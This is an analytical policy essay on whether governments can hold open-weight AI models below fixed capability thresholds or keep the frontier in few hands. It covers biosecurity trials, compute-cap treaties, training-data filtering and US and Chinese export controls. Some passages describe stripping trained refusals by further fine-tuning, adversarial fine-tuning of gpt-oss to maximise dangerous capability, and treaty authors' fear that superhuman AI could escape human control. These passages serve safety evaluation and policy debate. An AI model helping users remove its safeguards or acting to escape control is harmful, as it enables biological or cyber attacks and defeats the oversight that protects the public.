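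Forecasters took the result as mildly reassuring. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate includes accidents and counts an outbreak as major if it kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage.

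They also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. This offers another way to set a fixed threshold. A government could decide how much added risk it will accept, work out what trial result would imply that much, and treat any model that produces the result as over the threshold. The weak point is inferring the risk of an outbreak from laboratory success, which rests entirely on judgement.

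### Why hacking is easier to judge

Testers can let a hacking model attack a simulated network on its own and see within hours whether it got in. In biology, a model mostly gives advice, which a person has to carry out over weeks with real materials. Testers can't ethically make a dangerous biological agent to see whether the advice works, so they use harmless substitutes and stop well short of a weapon. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

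Because of these physical obstacles, an open-weight model that scores very well on biology tests may add less danger than one that scores equally well on hacking tests. The obstacles also give governments something to control besides the model. But they are getting smaller. Anthropic points to cheaper synthetic DNA, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment, which make materials less of a bottleneck.

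A hacking threshold that is too high is also easier to notice than a biological one. Attempts to break into computers are common, so a government will probably see the damage mount and can correct the threshold. Attempts at a biological attack are rare, so years without one would be weak evidence that the threshold was safe. Even small changes in probability matter, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target and a single successful attack could do enormous harm. If a major outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise in its yearly probability from 0.3% to 0.7% would add 400 expected deaths a year.

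This makes a cautious threshold easier to defend in biology, but it also makes waiting for better evidence riskier. METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use before each release. The trial of 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A late result is tolerable for a closed model because the developer can tighten the safeguards once it arrives. METR notes that the plan does not work for releases that nobody can roll back, and publishing a model's weights is one of these.

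## What would it take to keep every actor below a fixed level?

A fixed regime has to stop anyone from training a model that reaches the level, and stop anyone who has such a model from publishing the weights or letting them be stolen. Inspectors could plausibly control training for a few years, while it still takes a large data centre. Controlling releases is harder, because a single developer in any country can defeat the regime by publishing its weights. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had published a limit on how capable an open-weight model may be.

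### Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the plan that Toner was answering. Its malicious actors are terrorist groups and small pariah states. The United States and China would both have dangerous AI, and the plan relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain them, much as nuclear powers deter each other.

The plan's compute security measures treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras. They would also confirm the disposal of obsolete chips so that nobody could secretly resell them. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that each chip reported its location to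 within tens or hundreds of kilometres and stopped working unless it regularly received a new authorisation.

Information security covers the weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to keep out well-resourced terrorists and catch employees who would leak a model out of principle. They don't think companies can keep out a superpower's spies without crippling themselves, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies. They worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, since publication would also give terrorists the weights. They therefore suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model above a certain capability level, such as that of an expert virologist.

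Under the plan, companies that offer models as a service would safeguard them with trained refusals, filters and identity checks. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after verification. Governments would test the safeguards, since much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up.

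The case for controlling chips is based on a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks. This shows that compute matters a great deal, but the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year.

The red line on virology would also be hard to apply now. By 2025, Claude was outscoring virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and open-weight models have probably matched that generation of Claude since. Somebody has probably crossed the line already if the test defines an expert virologist, but perhaps nobody has if the standard is useful help in a real laboratory.

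### A treaty that caps everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, wants a limit that applies to superpowers too. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. They mainly fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control, but they also expect a halt to reduce misuse. Miotti (2023) had earlier proposed banning the development of AI above an agreed amount of compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

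The draft sorts new training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a low level of compute. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that amount, and the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss took about five times. Scher and colleagues set the level low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a catastrophically dangerous model and a cap that is too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

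Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at a realistic speed, they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. The chip limit therefore suits the ban well, as long as 10^24 FLOP remains the right threshold for the ban.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant way to check remotely what a chip is doing. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and if those failed, coalition members could disrupt their projects.

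The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research.

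Every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left other countries free to continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They accept that governments do not currently want such a treaty, and they propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

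### Why the cap has to keep falling

Suppose a government wants to block, permanently, whatever a developer can achieve with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. At the sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated, the cap after t years has to be:

cap = 10^26 / 6^t

After three years it is 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP then takes roughly 29,000 chips, and one of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 130. At the treaty's price for H100s, the chips cost around $900 million for the larger run and $4 million for the smaller one.

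A cluster of 29,000 such chips draws about 40 megawatts, enough for a small town. It needs a purpose-built site, a large grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Few organisations can afford such a cluster, and an order of that size would stand out to the manufacturer. A government could post inspectors at each site, have them count the chips, and require the operator to show what each large computing job was for.

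The smaller cluster is 17 ordinary servers, which draw about 200 kilowatts and fit in a few racks in a rented room. Universities, banks, drug companies and film studios have legitimate uses for that much computing. To find an organization secretly training a forbidden model, inspectors would need records of every small sale, the right to enter ordinary businesses, and a reliable way to tell training from other work. Cloud companies would have to monitor what each medium-sized customer did. A violator willing to train for 300 days would need only 45 chips.

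The speed at which governments would reach that stage depends on how fast training gets cheaper:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 29 | 3.3 |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 | 2.5 |

Scher and colleagues also use the threefold figure and conclude from it that the size of cluster inspectors must monitor shrinks threefold a year. Scher separately estimates a twentyfold figure for developers who are catching up. The table assumes chips no faster than the H100, so the true number needed would be smaller.

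A very low cap only postpones the problem. At the sixfold rate, the largest run the treaty would permit, 10^24 FLOP, could match what a 10^26 FLOP run does today in about two and a half years. The treaty lets its members change the thresholds, but if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such a model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say it would be wrong to do so even if it were possible. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, and another jump like that would leave inspectors little time to adjust.

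Controls inside the chips could in principle replace many of the visits. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that connect only to other approved chips and need permission to join a larger network or to switch from running models to training them. Such a chip would be as hard to misuse in a rented room as in a large data centre. But the treaty's drafters point out that an owner can decline to install the new software, and that remote checks are at an early stage. Built-in controls would therefore work best on chips not yet sold, and older chips would stay in use for years.

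### One release is enough

All of this concerns people who train their own models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model at the forbidden level, the number of chips needed to train one no longer matters.

Suppose ten developers can each build such a model, and each has a 90% chance of deciding to withhold the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold them is 0.9^10, or 35%. Even if each were 99% reliable, the chance that at least one published would be almost 10%. In practice the decisions aren't independent. Governments can press several companies at once to withhold their weights, but developers also watch their competitors, and a company whose rival has already published has less reason to hold back.

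Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to control training, and say controls on running models would be more invasive. If a model's weights are public, those controls would have to cover everyone with enough hardware to run it.

A fixed regime therefore has to test, before every release, what the model could do after a hostile user has altered it. The best-known attempt is the study OpenAI published alongside gpt-oss in August 2025, in which researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. In hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer.

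The altered gpt-oss model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both biology and hacking. Gpt-oss might have slightly extended what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI counted both results in favour of releasing the model.

A government that wants a fixed threshold should copy only the comparison with o3. Other open-weight models have improved since, so the comparison with them would permit much more dangerous releases today.

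Even a good test of this kind becomes outdated, because it shows how far OpenAI's own researchers could push the model with the methods of 2025. People will still have the weights in 2030, along with better training methods and better software for turning a model into an agent. A regulator would have to leave a margin for those improvements without knowing how large they will be.

### Leaving the knowledge out

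Because users can train refusals away, a developer can instead try to filter dangerous knowledge out of the model's training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering material relevant to biological threats out of the training text for some of them. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject and no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Protections that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

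That is a large improvement, though these are small models and an attacker could train for longer than the researchers did. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes what the model remembers but leaves its ability to read and reason about a document. As models get better at reasoning, they may depend less on what they remember.

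Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is fairly specialised, and most customers would not notice its absence. But a model that can find and fix software bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks even though Moonshot had cut its hacking data.

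Other methods may do better. In his Anthropic statement of July 2026, Dario Amodei described recent work on modular training by his company and AE Studio as promising for open-weight models. Hedlin wants the US government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the field to China. A good American model might well win customers from Chinese ones, but it would do less to hinder an attacker, who can choose the least safe model available.

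### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a well-known ranking for website programming, overtaking Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot published the full weights on July 27.

US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later joined. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that refused to sign. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

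Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do while keeping the weights secret. His second concern was misuse in hacking and biology, along with models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He wrote that open weights make these risks worse, but that a ban on use by American businesses would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

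He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China has as much reason to fear them as anyone.

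He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case, as with the US Covid vaccine programme.

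Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei's point about who a ban would restrain holds regardless of his motives.

He proposes testing to settle whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, but he does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Testing protects people only if failing models are barred from release. In that case, mandatory testing amounts to a fixed threshold for open weights, which the developer's government has to enforce. Developers can respond to a failed test of a closed model by improving its safeguards, but this often won't work for an open-weight model because its users can remove them.

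### What American and Chinese rules require

In the United States, testing is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a 30-day window before release in which developers can show advanced models to the government, and it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. The government uses a classified process to decide which models qualify.

The White House completed the details in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they cover only closed models and state that nothing in them restricts open models after release. Officials told companies that the government would review a closed model for 30 days, while the developer limited its own employees' access and kept detailed logs. This is odd for nonproliferation, because the government most closely scrutinizes the models that developers can still withdraw.

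That may have changed. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House had still not published its framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Including open models would make little difference to Chinese developers, who have no particular reason to volunteer. The best open-weight models are also months behind the frontier, so the framework would miss them even if they were dangerous.

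The US government has considered other measures against Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists an order that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they host such models, an advisory against using them, and trade restrictions on the developers. As of October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). The debate continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

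Export law is no help either. A US rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

China closely regulates public AI services, but as of August 2026 it had no law limiting the publication of model weights. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and 748 generative AI services had done so by the end of 2025. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is confident that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. The government allowed the release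 of Kimi K3, so it presumably found the risk acceptable.

China has several reasons to favor open weights. They bring Chinese companies customers, investors and goodwill abroad. They also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the leading models, and let the army and the banks run those models offline on secret data. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication adds little danger for China. Few people have enough computing power to threaten its security with such a model, the engineer said, and the United States, which does, already has better models. This reasoning leaves out criminals who need to run only one copy to do harm.

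Chinese scholars have proposed limits on releasing AI models. At a court round table in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic models, but they would submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive models closed. The middle level depends on where the frontier is. Huang Li proposed a fixed threshold that would bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

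By July, the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Webster thinks hacking attacks on Chinese interests are more likely to trigger a clampdown than dissidents using AI, because the state already monitors its domestic internet heavily. If he is right, China may restrict releases only after somebody has used an open-weight model against it, by which time that model's weights will already be public.

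### More intrusive and less effective

The fall from 29,000 chips to 130 puts numbers on Toner's objection that enforcing a fixed target becomes more intrusive and less effective.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan develop the objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where nonproliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because its methods are widely known and rivals match the leaders within months. To contain dangerous abilities, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then even paid access to closed ones, which would give them continuing power over what people may build and publish.

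Chips are a real bottleneck for anyone training a model at a capability level that no published model has reached, so dismissing them altogether is too hasty. Dismissing them is right for levels that open models have already reached.

By their essay's standard, a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The draft treaty would do the first two on a very large scale. For example, a university with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site, although it had harmed nobody.

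Americans have resisted some controls on dangerous technology and accepted others. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a version that applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But when the FBI expanded its surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, the country accepted it. Kapoor and Narayanan want anyone who favours controls on AI to say in advance where the controls would stop.

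One answer is to make the controls temporary. A government could promise to end its inspections once a forbidden training run needed fewer than 1,000 chips, before inspectors had any reason to enter ordinary businesses. If such a run needed 29,000 chips at the start, it would reach that point after about 1.9 years if training needs fell sixfold a year, or 3.1 years if they fell threefold. Two years is much longer than the present delay of a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restrictions might help in the short run, and Toner could accept delaying open releases by a year or two. But the delay is short now because developers publish, so inspecting data centres would lengthen it only if the developers permitted to train also agreed to keep their weights closed.

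The other answer is to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is why the treaty restricts research. If the restrictions cut the yearly fall from sixfold to twofold, it would take 10.8 years instead of 4.2 before 16 chips could train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. No other measure in the treaty would extend its life as much.

Restricting research is also the measure that intrudes most on freedom of speech and inquiry. Scher and colleagues call it controversial and normally a bad idea, and defend it only as necessary. Governments have done it before, for example by limiting the publication of nuclear research. But ideas are harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count. During the fight over encryption, the source code of one banned algorithm was short enough for protesters to wear on T-shirts. Interviews and whistleblowers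 would also catch less if AI systems did more of the research.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but argue that the present course threatens liberty more, because a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by keeping the system's powers narrow and open to public view, and by sharing control among several countries. This argument should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who mainly fears hackers and terrorists has much less reason to accept inspections of ordinary businesses and limits on research, especially for abilities that anyone can already download.

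## What would it take to keep the frontier in few hands?

A frontier-tracking regime can tolerate open-weight releases as long as the leaders stay ahead of them. That requires a government to limit the chips that rivals can get and to stop people from stealing or copying the newest models. The United States came closest to writing such a regime into law with a rule issued in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, but officials never enforced it.

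### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, covered both chips and model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both pretraining and later fine-tuning. Foreign developers would have needed one too if they had trained the model on chips made with US technology, as many did.

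Companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 favoured places, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could have moved weights almost anywhere outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, provided they met security conditions. Most other applicants would probably have been refused.

Published weights needed no licence, whatever their size. A closed model didn't need one either if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model. The technical notes expressed this second exemption in terms of compute. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model then needed a licence only if its training compute was above this line:

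line = the larger of 10^26 and N

In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold was 10^26. Suppose a company in another country then publishes the weights of a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match. N and the threshold both rise to 3 × 10^26. The day before, an American company needed a licence to give a Brazilian bank its own copy of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Now it doesn't, even though nobody in Washington has decided that the model is any safer. The company can classify the model on its own, using guidance from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

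The drafters accepted this because anyone planning an attack could download the best open-weight model, and so would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed one. Licensing those weights would therefore cost American companies money with no benefit. They also expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective.

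They left open weights alone because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation programs on them. Open-weight models were also weaker than closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because developers of closed models had better private methods.

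The argument about incentives holds for a closed model that is worse than an open one at everything, but it is weaker if the closed model is only worse on average. Kimi K3, for example, did much better on general tests than at building exploits, so a thief who wanted exploits might still prefer a closed model that scored lower overall.

The drafters justified strict licensing partly by the example of a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and keeps its full abilities permanently. But the same group could get those abilities without stealing anything once an open-weight model caught up. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the exemption, calls it a ratchet because it covers more closed models each time open models improve.

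The 10^26 floor would have been a bigger problem. The threshold could rise above it but never drop below it, even though training was becoming more efficient. Even if the government had enforced the rule, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its 2026 Claude models without a licence, because they took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Eighteen months in limbo

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the under secretary in charge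 of the bureau told enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

The Diffusion Rule's text nevertheless stayed in the regulations, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied. A year later, Quartz (2026) discussed whether Chinese AI companies had used this gap to buy advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replied in guidance dated May 31 that companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever they were, because that requirement predated the rule.

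The bureau formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, including the export category for model weights.

### Fast computers in the 1990s

The moving threshold had a precedent in US limits on exporting fast computers, which were useful for designing weapons and breaking codes. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

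| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, roughly doubling every year. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised it for much the same reason each time: ordinary computers had become so fast and so common that nobody could control their sale. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to reach the limits, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

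In 1995 the U.S. government wanted to review any sale of a 2,000-MTOPS computer to the Chinese army. By 2002 the army could buy a computer almost a hundred times faster without that review, although buyers working on nuclear weapons or missiles still faced separate restrictions. The limits still covered the fastest machines of the day, but they didn't restrict any particular speed for long.

Someone had to decide on each increase in the computer export threshold, and a 1997 law gave Congress 180 days to review some of them. But under the Diffusion Rule, a foreign company could have raised the threshold overnight by publishing a model's weights.

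### How large a lead?

A government that wants to stay ahead also has to decide how large a lead it wants. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) describes a change in American export policy. Under the earlier "sliding scale" approach, the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

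The difference grows with time. Suppose a new generation of chips comes out every two years and is twice as fast as the last. Under the sliding scale, the government lets a rival buy anything two generations old, so the rival's chips are always a quarter as fast as the best. If the government instead freezes the limit at that level, the best chips are 4 times as fast as the rival's at first, 8 times as fast after two years and 32 times as fast after six.

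So seeking the largest possible lead at the frontier means setting a fixed threshold for chips. This is more practical than a fixed threshold for models, because chips can't be downloaded. But a fixed chip threshold works only until the rival can make better chips at home.

### Chips, weights and copying

The controls of October 2022, announced the month after Sullivan's speech, therefore required exporters to get a licence to send China either the most advanced AI chips or certain machines used to make them. Without the equipment controls, limits on chip sales would mostly give Chinese manufacturers more customers. In 2023 the bureau adjusted the technical limits and added more countries. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to work on large models, and more tools for etching, depositing material and printing circuits.

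A lead in chips matters little if somebody can copy the finished model. The Diffusion Rule treated even one leak of advanced weights as an extreme risk, because anyone who has the weights can instantly send copies around the world. Its licences would have required security measures for weights stored abroad. An export rule does much less to protect models on servers in the United States, where much of the theft risk lies. To protect those models, the government would need security standards for the leading domestic developers.

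The third way to catch up is distillation, which the Diffusion Rule did little to restrict. The rule put no new limits on using a closed model through an app or programming interface, and its drafters saw continued worldwide access as an advantage. A rival can use that access to collect the answers it needs for distillation. A Chinese company could have distilled an American model and published the result. If that had become the best open-weight model, it could have raised the rule's threshold for every closed model.

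Developers can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each can use, hiding the model's reasoning steps and closing accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. But a patient rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and the checks inconvenience honest customers. A government can penalise firms that resell access to the companies doing the distilling, or put those companies on a trade blacklist, which Washington had not yet done by October 2026.

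The surest protection is for a developer to keep its best model in-house. The developer then gives up the revenue from selling it, and the people who defend hospitals and power grids can't use it unless the developer makes an exception for them.

### American chip policy in 2026

The United States loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Officials now judge each application on its merits. Among other conditions, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

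This partly restored the sliding scale. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so China could buy good chips while the best ones stayed restricted.

The November rule addresses a different route, in which Chinese companies rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Customers with a US parent are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

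Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold for "large amounts" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At a realistic speed, that many chips perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days and could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to evade the threshold by splitting a large run between sites, but a patient developer can still train a useful model below it.

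Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from publication to obtain a licence, a period that ends in February 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays another rule, which would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, until at least January 10, 2027.

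Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use their firm's data to estimate the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. That much power could run about a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer, faster chips. A million H100s would be enough for about 37 clusters that could each complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days. The chips are presumably spread among many owners, so no single Chinese developer has close to the total. The estimate also comes from only one firm, and smuggling is hard to measure.

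### Do the controls lengthen the delay?

They should, at least on paper. If controls leave a follower with 1/k of the compute it would otherwise have, the catch-up formula adds this many years to its wait:

extra wait = ln(k) / ln(g)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g = 6 each year, halving the follower's compute adds 4.6 months to its lag, and cutting it to a tenth adds 15 months. With g = 10, the added lags are 3.6 months and a year. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, so even halving their developers' compute could roughly double their lag.

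In practice, the delay has not grown that way. UK AISI's estimate of the delay for hacking fell between 2025 and July 2026, and Epoch AI's average delay for general ability rose by only a month. Chip controls were in force throughout, and the leading open-weight developers were mostly Chinese.

This doesn't prove that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese developers might have caught up sooner or overtaken the leaders. Distillation, smuggling and rented chips may each have offset part of the controls' effect. The Diffusion Rule attributed the lag of open-weight models in early 2025 partly to a lack of compute. The November restrictions are too recent to have changed any model now available.

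However, compute is not the only cause of the delay. Amazon faces no chip controls in the United States, yet its open-weight Ergo trailed the closed frontier by almost twice as long as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. (Amazon was aiming for a cheap model, so Ergo may be weak evidence of the best Amazon could do.) Controls on sales to China also don't stop an American or French company from publishing a model. If Chinese developers fell two years behind, the delay would depend on the next-best developer willing to publish.

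The controls probably affect what China can do with a model more than when it gets one. A developer can train a capable model with a few thousand good chips, but a country needs far more chips to run millions of copies for its army, companies and researchers. Being able to run that many copies matters a great deal in a rivalry between states but hardly at all to a criminal.

### What a moving line protects

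Suppose the leading developers reach a new dangerous ability every six months, and open-weight models follow six months behind. After five years, the leaders have reached ten such abilities. Anyone can download models with nine of them, and one is still closed. If the government doubles the delay to a year, two are still closed.

If the delay stays at six months but progress doubles in speed, a new dangerous ability arrives every three months. After five years, two abilities are still closed, the same number as under the doubled delay, and 18 are open. By a frontier-tracking measure, the United States would be doing equally well in both cases, but a terrorist would have more than twice as many dangerous abilities to choose from if progress were faster.

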